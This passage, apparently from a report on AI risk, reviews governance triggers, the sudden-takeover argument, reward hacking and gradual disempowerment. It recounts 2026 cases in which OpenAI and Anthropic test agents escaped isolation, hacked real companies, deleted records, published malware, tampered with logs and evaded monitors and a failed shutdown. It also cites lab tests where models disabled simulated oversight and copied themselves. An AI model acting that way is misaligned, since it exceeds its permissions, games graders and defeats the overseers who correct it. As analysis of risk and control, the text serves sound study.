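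Slow adoption of AI can weaken governments. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American and British civil servants working in sensitive areas cannot easily use the most powerful models available to the public. If companies and criminals adopt new tools within weeks while ministries take years, the ministries' caution puts them further behind.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strong for changes that require millions of people to reorganise their work, including most effects on jobs, medicine and teaching. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, biological weapons and research inside AI companies. They could answer that attackers also face practical obstacles and that defenders have AI too, as the PHP case shows. This is least convincing for biology, where the defence has to reach people one at a time.

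### Preparing before the evidence is in

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems can be left for very capable AI to solve. For example, there is little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find far more quickly. But new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate even with brilliant advice, and the officials in office when AI starts improving rapidly will probably have been chosen long before.

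Some deals can also be made only early on. While neither the United States nor China knows which will lead in AI, each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the future's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of it. Once one side has won, it has little reason to share. But it is hard to make a promise that the winner could not later break.

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence appears. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, because a series of modest advances might otherwise never cause alarm. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes independent reviews or suspensions that start automatically when AI shows certain abilities or certain incidents occur, with a review of the arrangements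 every three or six months. Liu similarly proposes funds for workers and regions that pay out without a new political decision.

Triggers are a sensible answer to Collingridge's dilemma, since people can debate a rule while the technology is still easy to steer and apply it only if the danger becomes real. But nobody has tested Xavier's scheme, and California's threshold shows that a well-meant indicator can easily miss its target. Regular revision would help, as would better data, much of which only AI companies have. Chan and colleagues therefore want standard reports to governments and auditors on how much research AI does and how fast algorithms improve. They also warn that a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except one it favours.

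Governments could also act faster. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing emergency plans for sudden unemployment or international crises and using AI safely in policymaking. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that governments pay technical experts more and stop rejecting skilled applicants who lack formal qualifications. These reforms are worthwhile even if progress slows, so they are easier to justify than measures needed only in an intelligence explosion.

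MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose starting the intelligence explosion earlier. If researchers found more algorithmic improvements now, fewer would remain for AI to find all at once, and the fastest period of progress would be less extreme. But this would also leave fewer years to prepare, so it makes sense only if institutions learn more from living with powerful AI than from planning for it.

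Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can correct after a mistake. According to Genus and Stirling, he recommended keeping several options open and preferred many small units to a few large, specialised ones. AI is developing in the opposite direction. Bengio and colleagues report that a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, already underlie applications in health care, finance and education, so one fault could spread through all of them. A hospital or tax office that can switch to another supplier, or go back to doing the work by hand, does not need to predict which fault will appear.

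## How could people lose control of AI suddenly?

A hospital can replace a faulty AI system as long as the system cannot prevent it. The fear is that a very capable AI could stop people from replacing it, causing a sudden loss of control. I. J. Good's proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it is strange, because it relies on the very machine that people need to control. The takeover argument describes what might happen if the machine were not docile.

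Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They distinguish this from a slower form, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their own influence fades. The argument for a sudden takeover has four premises:

1. AI becomes far more capable than people.
2. Its aims differ from those its makers intended.
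3. Most aims are easier to achieve with more resources and without human correction.
4. People cannot detect or stop the AI in time.

The economist Jakub Growiec (2024), in *Existential Risk from Transformative AI*, accepts all four premises and considers human extinction the default outcome unless someone solves the problem of giving AI the right aims. Other experts find this implausible. Bengio and colleagues report that these experts expect that AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. The argument needs every premise, so a good objection to any of them weakens it.

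### AI becomes far more capable than people

An intelligence explosion would be the fastest route to such an AI, though slower progress could also produce one. Bengio and colleagues list the abilities that would matter most in an AI, including carrying out long plans, deceiving people, recognising tests, evading oversight and copying itself to other computers. It would need several of these at once. In the evidence they reviewed, up to December 2025, AI agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves. The finding about long tasks already looks out of date, because in 2026 Anthropic described test runs in which a single agent worked at breaking into computer systems for 10 to 34 hours.

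The main objection is that AI may become superhuman only in some fields. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could surpass humans in computer security and mathematics long before it does so in general, which would give society more time. The usual reply is that control of computers would be enough, because so much depends on them. In *Sztuczna inteligencja i wzrost gospodarczy w perspektywie technologicznej osobliwości* ("Artificial intelligence and economic growth in the perspective of the technological singularity"), Growiec (2025) points out that electricity, transport and supply chains already rely on the internet.

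An AI skilled only at hacking could do enormous damage, but hacking alone would not give it lasting control. Until robots can run power stations and repair computers, an AI that disabled human society would soon stop working too. It would have to keep many people working for it by paying, deceiving or threatening them. This dependence on people makes an early takeover less likely, but it would lessen as robots improve.

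### Its aims differ from those its makers intended

Developers cannot directly write the aims they want into an AI, so much of its training works by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader measures only a stand-in for what the developers want, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training therefore reinforces anything that passes the tests, including cheating, which researchers call reward gaming or reward hacking.

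Cheating can spread even if it is rare at first. Suppose a system makes 10,000 attempts at hard tasks. In 9,900 of them it works honestly and succeeds 1 percent of the time. In the other 100 it tries to cheat and succeeds half the time. The grader rewards 99 honest attempts and 50 cheats, so about a third of the rewarded attempts are cheats, although the system tried to cheat only 1 percent of the time. If the tasks are impossible to do honestly, every rewarded attempt is a cheat.

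OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game in which an AI learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. It also describes a recent case in which an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original and received a high reward.

Even with a perfect grader, an AI can learn the wrong goal from correct scores. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect a coin, which was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Growiec compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced a species that pursues many other goals. He notes that the comparison is imperfect because AI developers try to check and correct their results, while nothing did this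 for evolution.

Repairing these faults is harder than it sounds, although sceptics can reply that they are ordinary ones that developers find and fix. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in grading. They also report that penalising this can teach a system to hide it from monitors, because undetected cheating scores as well as honest work.

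There is strong evidence that training often produces behaviour nobody intended, but much weaker evidence that it produces an AI with a lasting aim of its own, which it would pursue from one task to the next. An AI might take over without such an aim, because it could do great harm while trying to complete a single task.

### What happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into computer systems. The tests were supposed to keep the agents off the internet and mostly isolated from one another. The agents found ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the tests. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's research network. Chan and colleagues put the number of agents at roughly 1,200 and say the agents tried to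 tamper with the records of their actions.

OpenAI names cheating as a primary cause. The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93 percent were among those 198. Most agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, but they continued the attack because they had wrongly concluded that the grader would also check how they found the answer.

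The agents also influenced one another. One wrote that it should not harm real systems, then went ahead after another agent told it to. Others refused to take part, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. The company later found a fourth. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise, and deleted some of the company's records.

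Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had often written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had instead concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model admitted more often that it might do harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

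| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Roughly 1,200, which coordinated | One at a time |
| Aims beyond the assigned task | Some agents sought access that would help the group | None found |
| Attempts to hide actions | Some tampering with records | None found |
| Main causes, according to the company | Cheating, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, adopting other agents' goals | Biased reasoning and recklessness |

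In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* argues that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's models would have hacked anyone without prompting. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argues that critics were playing down the first publicly known attack of its kind by autonomous agents.

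The companies do have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation of the OpenAI incident, and METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's. It is true that people prompted the models to attack practice targets, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face.

The conditions were also unusual, since both companies had switched off safeguards they use in their products. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its four incidents. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately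 given it internet access.

People regained control every time, so none of these incidents was a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. They are good evidence that AI can ignore limits while pursuing a task, but we can't infer much from them about what an AI would do if it could permanently escape correction.

### Most aims are easier to achieve with more resources and without correction

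An AI can seek power without valuing it. An AI trying to finish a task will fail if someone switches it off or changes its aim, and it will often do better with more money, computers or information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this tendency "instrumental convergence". In Growiec's summary, almost any sufficiently capable AI would protect itself and its goals, gather resources, use them efficiently and look for ways to improve itself.

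Laboratory tests have produced simple versions of this behaviour. Bengio and colleagues report that models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight, then made false statements about it. In another test, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own program to a new server. The 2026 incidents add examples from real systems. When Claude Mythos 5 needed to pay for a service, it looked for money, and some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks to gain access that might help the group.

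But seizing control or resources is not always worthwhile for an AI, even when they would help with its task. An AI with a small task may finish it sooner by asking for help than by fighting for control, and seizing resources could provoke people into stopping it. Training can also teach an AI to stop. OpenAI now rewards models for reporting that a task is broken or impossible. One of Anthropic's research models ended its attack once it identified the target as real, although it continued in most of the reruns.

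Supporters of the premise reply that developers have a reason to train persistence, because customers want agents that keep working on long, difficult projects. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and that some took greater risks the longer they reasoned. This supports a modest version of the premise, in which an AI takes whatever access its task seems to require. The claim that almost any capable AI would try to permanently escape human correction still rests mainly on theory.

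### People cannot detect or stop the AI in time

In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand why this mattered, and only an alert on July 19 led investigators to the agents. OpenAI already had tools that check models' written reasoning for signs of danger, but was not using them on these tests. It later estimated that the tools would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in January and went unnoticed until August.

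OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the incident and to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach a "Critical" level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at that level requires safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also set time limits for handling worrying activity. Monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting it, and staff must then pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

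A second escape followed on September 20, when a research model got out of a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model reached a public chatbot service and that OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This time, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. But Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

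OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, with live internet access blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). In August, OpenAI had said it was introducing clearer rules on who can stop a training run and who can approve restarting it. Such rules help only if the shutdown mechanism works, and a more capable AI might try to disable it before anyone uses it.

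Monitoring often relies on what a model writes while it reasons, and that writing can mislead. When Anthropic tested one new monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed it because the model's claims about being in a simulation were persuasive. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told Fortune that the company designs its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their written reasoning. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the same kind of behaviour, but the company tested them on incidents it already knew about.

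Automating AI research could remove many of the people who would notice a problem. An engineer who writes a training program and reads its results may spot something odd. If AI writes the program, runs it and summarises the results, the engineer sees only the summary. Chan and colleagues warn that people could lose both the opportunity to find problems and the expertise to recognise them. An AI with the wrong aims could then pass those aims on to its successors by interfering with their training.

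AI could also do some of the checking, as fast as the systems it checks, and could speed up safety research. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem, and add that recent models have become harder to oversee. Good's proviso has the same difficulty, because people would rely on AI to tell them whether AI was under control and would need an independent way to know whether the answer was honest.

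Switching everything off would be an unreliable last resort. Chan and colleagues think more capable AI systems might keep running on computers outside their owners' control. Shutting down the internet to stop them would also cut off services that billions of people need. Growiec notes that in the year 1000, when people lived without such networks, the world's population was only about 267 million. Governments might therefore hesitate, especially while the danger was uncertain.

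Growiec thinks that people cannot learn to control very capable AI by trial and error, because the first AI able to resist correction would prevent a second attempt. The events of 2026 partly support the opposite view. The escapes did limited damage, and companies used them to improve monitoring and isolation. Anthropic's newer models also behaved better in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, taking a severely harmful action in roughly 30 percent of runs instead of 80. But they behaved better only after writing, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real situations. Learning from small failures works only if they resemble the large ones, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may look different.

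### Why developers race although they see the danger

Developers could reduce these risks by moving more slowly, but each has a strong financial reason not to. Growiec attributes this to the economics of software, which costs a great deal to develop and very little to copy. The company with the best product can therefore serve most of the market and keep rivals out. If an AI could do all essential work, companies would be competing for nearly the whole economy. The AI's maker would also choose its goals, which might give the company far more influence over humanity's future than its market share alone would.

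A simple game shows why the race can continue. Two companies compete for a market worth 100, and each can either be careful or rush. If only one rushes, it wins. Otherwise, each has an even chance of winning. The chance of a catastrophe, in which both get nothing, is 5 percent if both are careful, 20 percent if one rushes and 35 percent if both do. The numbers are invented, and the table gives one company's average gain.

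| What the two companies do | Winner takes the whole market | Winner takes 55, loser takes 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| It rushes, its rival is careful | 80 | 44 |
| It is careful, its rival rushes | 0 | 36 |
| Both rush | 32.5 | 32.5 |

If the winner takes everything, each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both then rush and get 32.5 each, although they would have got 47.5 each if both had been careful. This can happen even if both understand the danger and care about it. If the loser keeps almost half the market, each company does better by being careful, again whatever its rival does, and the race ends. Under either market split, the companies don't count the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, which would far exceed their own losses.

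Companies will race if they expect the market to have a single winner, even though it did not yet look that way in 2026, when several had models of similar ability. Disagreement about the danger makes matters worse. If ten companies can each build a risky system and nine think it too dangerous, the most optimistic one can still build it and expose everyone to the risk. Growiec cites this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, as a reason to expect someone to release a very capable AI too early.

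OpenAI's pauses show that developers sometimes stop despite competition. The company accepted what it called significant costs and delays, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. But the pauses lasted only days or weeks, and they followed failures. A developer that stopped for years would probably fall behind its rivals.

Companies could escape the trap by agreeing to slow down together. Anthropic supports coordinated pacing that outsiders can verify. Verification matters because a company that secretly broke the agreement in the winner-takes-all game would raise its gain from 47.5 to 80. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop ways of checking compliance before they need them. Growiec also favours a temporary slowdown, to give researchers time to learn how to give AI the right aims. If that proved impossible, he doubts that countries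 could coordinate a permanent halt.

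## Could people lose control gradually, without any AI revolt?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence in small steps even if every AI system did what its users asked. Companies, governments and audiences would replace people with AI because it was cheaper or better. Institutions have served people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, and they might stop if they no longer needed people in those roles. Slowing down until AI was reliably obedient would therefore not remove this threat to human control.

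People can hand decisions to AI without losing control, since they often delegate a task and later take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it.

### Why institutions have served people

People influence institutions directly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need their work and cooperation. A government that ruins its workers soon has little to tax, and soldiers who hate their orders may refuse them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second kind of influence matters more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. The claim is hard to test for the same reason.

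Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and most consumers get their money by working. Companies grow, ship and sell coffee because people want it and can pay for it. If AI did most of the work and labour's share of income fell, companies could earn more by selling computers and energy to one another than by selling goods to people. A manager who disliked this could do little alone, because a company that had people check every decision would lose business to faster rivals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI working alone. That early stage could look reassuring because people would still sign the contracts.

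Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable or even get richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first could lead to the second through competition for things in fixed supply, such as land. If people had 1 percent of all income, and everyone spent the same fraction of income on land, people could rent only 1 percent of the land. Food and housing might become unaffordable while entertainment cost almost nothing.

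Culture has depended on people too. Beliefs and customs spread from person to person, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with their communities. This imperfect limit would weaken further if AI systems wrote, recommended and passed on most ideas. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, and developers now usually train their products not to do this, so the case shows only that a cultural pattern can survive partly through machines.

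Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and carry out orders. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, gives an ancient example of how weapons can change this need. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite of warriors in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Autonomous weapons could reverse this change by letting a government fight, or police its own citizens, with very few people. AI could also draft and interpret laws until nobody could follow them without its help.

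### How one loss could lead to another

If the economy could run without people, the government might still protect them, and they might use their votes to restrain the government. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these protections would last. AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and the resulting laws could raise their profits further. Some protections would also create new weaknesses.

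| Attempted protection | Possible side effect |
|---|---|
| The state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income | People depend on a state that no longer depends on them |
| The state restricts harmful AI-made media | The government gains power over what people read and believe |
| Voters get more direct power over the state | Manipulated public opinion has more effect on policy |

People could lose control without anyone planning it. A country that accepted slower growth to keep people in charge could fall behind countries that did not, and the most powerful economies might end up being those whose citizens had the least influence.

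However, reforms can spread between institutions just as damage can. Kulveit and colleagues describe the links between institutions as neutral towards human values, so a healthy democracy could use them to reform the economy, just as a rich company could use them to corrupt the state. Their argument makes a self-reinforcing decline plausible, but it does not show that decline would spread faster than reform.

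### A state that lives on AI

Taxation is the easiest part of the argument to compare with experience, because some governments already get much of their money from oil. In the earlier example, the economy grows from 100 to 6,000 while total wages stay at 60. Suppose the government taxes all income at 30 percent.

| | Economy of 100 | Economy of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Total wages | 60 | 60 |
| Government revenue | 30 | 1,800 |
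| Share of revenue from wages | 60 percent | 1 percent |
| Revenue lost if wages halve | 30 percent | 0.5 percent |

A government that neglected schools and hospitals until wages halved would lose almost a third of its revenue in the smaller economy, but the loss would barely affect its budget in the larger one. Drago and Laine call this loss of the incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that many economists believe afflicts countries rich in oil or minerals.

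Political scientists call a country that lives on such income a rentier state. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, trace the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy. He observed that a government with enough oil money can manage without taxing its citizens, which leaves it freer to buy off or coerce its critics. Later writers summed up the theory as "no representation without taxation".

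Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If governments came to rely on AI companies in a similar way, Drago and Laine would see it as a sign that the curse had begun. They expect it to be stronger than the oil version, because oil eventually runs out and an oil state still needs people as soldiers and officials.

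Oil states have a much more mixed record than the word "curse" suggests. Drago and Laine themselves cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt share more of the money. Norway, which was a stable democracy long before it found oil, has saved over $300,000 per citizen in a public fund.

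Smith and Waldner go further. They accept that most published research finds that oil harms democracy, but they think the effect is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. After correcting for the unusual survival of the small oil states there, they find no evidence of a political curse. Latin American oil producers became democratic, and in recent decades oil may even have helped some new democracies last.

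This seriously weakens the view that governments neglect people whenever they stop needing their taxes. But it is weaker evidence about AI, because every oil state has still needed people to run it. The shah of Iran had plenty of oil money and still lost power in the 1979 revolution. Oil removed one reason to keep citizens content, but AI could remove several at once, which no country has experienced.

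But the larger economy could afford redistribution much more easily. Doubling every worker's income would take only about 3 percent of government revenue. Rich democracies already support many retired people who pay little tax on work, although those people have votes and working relatives. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) treats the breakdown of democratic institutions as an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI could also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

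*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends taxing AI before governments lose their reason to help citizens. It supports this by claiming that most people in states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's health record. Its argument for taxing early is stronger. But a tax on AI would also make the government more dependent on AI companies, so it would matter a great deal who controlled the money and whether a later government could divert it.

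### Would the rich and powerful be safe?

Company owners might seem certain to gain from all this. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that competition could displace them as well. His thought experiment, which draws on ecological economics, combines superintelligent machines with governments that leave markets almost entirely alone. Companies grow mainly by reinvesting the earnings they keep:

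retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

Suppose two companies of equal size each earn 20 percent a year on their capital. One pays half its profit to its owners and grows 10 percent a year, while the other reinvests all of it and grows 20 percent. After 30 years the second company is almost 14 times as large as the first. Competition therefore favours companies that pay workers and shareholders as little as possible.

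Reinvestment alone does not hurt shareholders, because they own a bigger company as a result. They lose out if the fastest-growing companies have no human owners who can demand the money, perhaps because the companies own one another. By then AI would also have taken over the work of senior managers and investors. Pueyo calls the remaining role of human owners "parasitic" and doubts that it could last. Companies would keep producing for one another, and their growth would serve no human purpose.

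Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning the main assets of one period did not guarantee power in the next. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the case is weaker evidence that people would lose it to machines.

Pueyo's conclusion also depends heavily on his assumption that there are almost no political limits. Governments write company law, so they could require every company to have human owners who can replace its management. He replies that global competition would make such rules hard to introduce and enforce. This seems right for a country acting alone, but less so for a group of countries that controlled most of the world's computing power.

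He nevertheless finds some hope in the argument, because rich people can protect themselves from many environmental and social problems but not from this one, which gives them a selfish reason to support reform. He favours degrowth, an economy organised around cooperation and sufficiency instead of expansion. However, elites might instead try even harder to win the race.

### When small crises add up

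Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a more violent route, the "accumulative" hypothesis. In this scenario, many ordinary AI systems cause limited damage in different parts of society, and the damage spreads and combines until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse. She contrasts this with the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent AI causes a sudden catastrophe.

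Her example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, surveillance has spread even in democracies, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Household devices give hackers many ways into important networks. A cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

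Kasirzadeh describes institutions that stop working. In gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, institutions may instead work very efficiently while people lose their influence over them. A country could go through this with low crime, fast growth and excellent public services, which would make the danger harder to notice.

Damage from AI accumulates only if society repairs itself more slowly than AI damages it. As an invented example, suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience, loses 10 in each disruption, and regains 8 before the next. After 30 disruptions it has 40 units left, so an attack that removes 50 destroys it, although it would have survived the same attack at the start. If it regained all 10 units each time, it would still survive the attack after 30 disruptions.

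Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but societies recovered, so it does not support the claim that such a collapse would be permanent.

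Her account leads to different precautions. International control of the most advanced AI might prevent a sudden takeover, but it would miss smaller harms that build up over time. She proposes detecting these with a network of agencies that each watch one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts treat people as onlookers. The accounts describe many ways in which one harm makes the next more likely, but none in which harm provokes people into stopping it. He thinks a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely because people have so often organised to resist disruptive technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing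 Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules on the use of AI.

How people respond also depends on what they believe AI is doing to them. Jedlička notes that if a company dismisses workers, its real reasons may matter less than whom the public blames. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and income depend on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence. The division could deepen as some people grow fond of AI companions and others resent machines that guide their choices. Countries would differ too, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and traditions. He therefore expects many paths, some of which might still end in disempowerment.

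Jedlička's criticism is mostly fair, though both accounts include more resistance than he acknowledges. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, but they expect governments to use AI to predict and prevent it. Kasirzadeh's curve of growing damage includes temporary recoveries, and she leaves open when stabilising feedback would fail. Jedlička's historical cases also only partly support his argument, because he acknowledges that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived.

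He mainly proposes separating the technological singularity from a "social singularity", a rupture in society caused by the expectation that a technological singularity is near. This rupture could happen even if the technology never arrived. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers withdraw their money because they believe a bank will fail, and so cause it to fail. With AI, the prediction could instead make itself false if enough people believed that a singularity was coming and forced governments to stop it.

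To count as a rupture, the response must be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. Protests and slow regulation do not qualify by themselves. Jedlička allows that a rupture might halt AI, speed it up, or strengthen existing rulers if they suppressed the rupture. He does not specify the conditions that would lead to each outcome, so the concept predicts little on its own. But it does point to a gap in forecasts that assume public behaviour will stay fixed until the technology is finished.

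### Resistance without economic leverage

The hardest question for Jedlička is whether resistance would still work once the economy no longer needed people. Strikes work because they are expensive for employers. Korinek and Suh's example, in which wages rise almost sevenfold before they collapse, gives a rough idea of how long strikes would remain effective. If 1 percent of workers went on strike when machines could do 80 percent of tasks, output would fall by about 0.9 percent, nearly as much as before automation began. At 91 percent of tasks, the same strike would reduce output by only about 0.1 percent.

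Workers would thus keep most of their leverage until late in the process, then lose it quickly. But they would have little reason to strike while their wages were rising. The timing of a social singularity therefore matters. People could act while employers and governments still needed them if they responded to the expectation of harm, but they might act too late if they waited for the harm itself.

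Revolt could also become harder. Drago and Laine expect surveillance to expose most threats to a government and cheap autonomous drones to defeat armed uprisings. Even a ruler who shared wealth out of fear of revolt could then stop. They conclude that a country probably needs to be a democracy already to escape the intelligence curse.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts instead that AI will leave authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Their rulers would face more unemployed and angry citizens while depending on AI systems that they could not fully control and that hackers could attack. Machines also lack the loyalty and willingness to sacrifice on which strong states have relied. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would make any ruler permanently safe, but citizens might not benefit, because a ruler could lose control to the AI instead of to them.

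Another objection is that economic incentives act too slowly to be the main danger. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one critic argues that AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying would probably take away people's power first. The reply is that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role, while propaganda is a separate threat that the essays mention only in passing. Both points can be true, which suggests protecting elections, courts and armies from misuse without waiting for signs of economic decline.

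Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking what share of national income goes to AI, as distinct from labour and ordinary capital, and what share of major business decisions AI makes. They also suggest limits on what AI may own or decide, faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries would gain more by evading them as AI improved. They think nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

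## Could the transformation split societies and the world?

AI could weaken some people much more than others, and a divided population would find it harder to agree on a response. Societies could fragment into groups that stop cooperating in four ways. Gaps in income and access could grow within countries. They could also grow between countries. Power could gather in a few companies, states or people. And people could lose the shared information they need to argue from the same facts.

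The danger of fragmentation is greater when a group no longer needs the others or no longer believes anything they say. A society can be unequal without fragmenting, because rich and poor people still cooperate when one works for the other or when both accept the same election result. By 2026, computing power was already highly concentrated, while AI's effect on incomes was small and hard to measure.

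### Gaps within countries

AI divides a population when some people use it to do more and others only compete with it. Ownership also matters because, in many models of wages, a growing share of the gains goes to the owners of capital. Older digital divides could add to the problem. *Social Risks of Digital Transformation* links the spread of the internet to unequal knowledge and opportunity, and it links heavy digital consumption to weaker human relations.

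The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has studied these gaps in Asia and the Pacific, home to over 55 percent of the world's people. According to its *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), women's jobs are nearly twice as exposed to automation as men's, and youth employment is already falling in the most exposed roles, especially at ages 22 to 25. Women in South Asia are also up to 40 percent less likely than men to own a smartphone, so they can face more competition from AI and have less chance to use it. A job is "exposed" if AI could do many of its tasks, but exposed jobs will not necessarily disappear.

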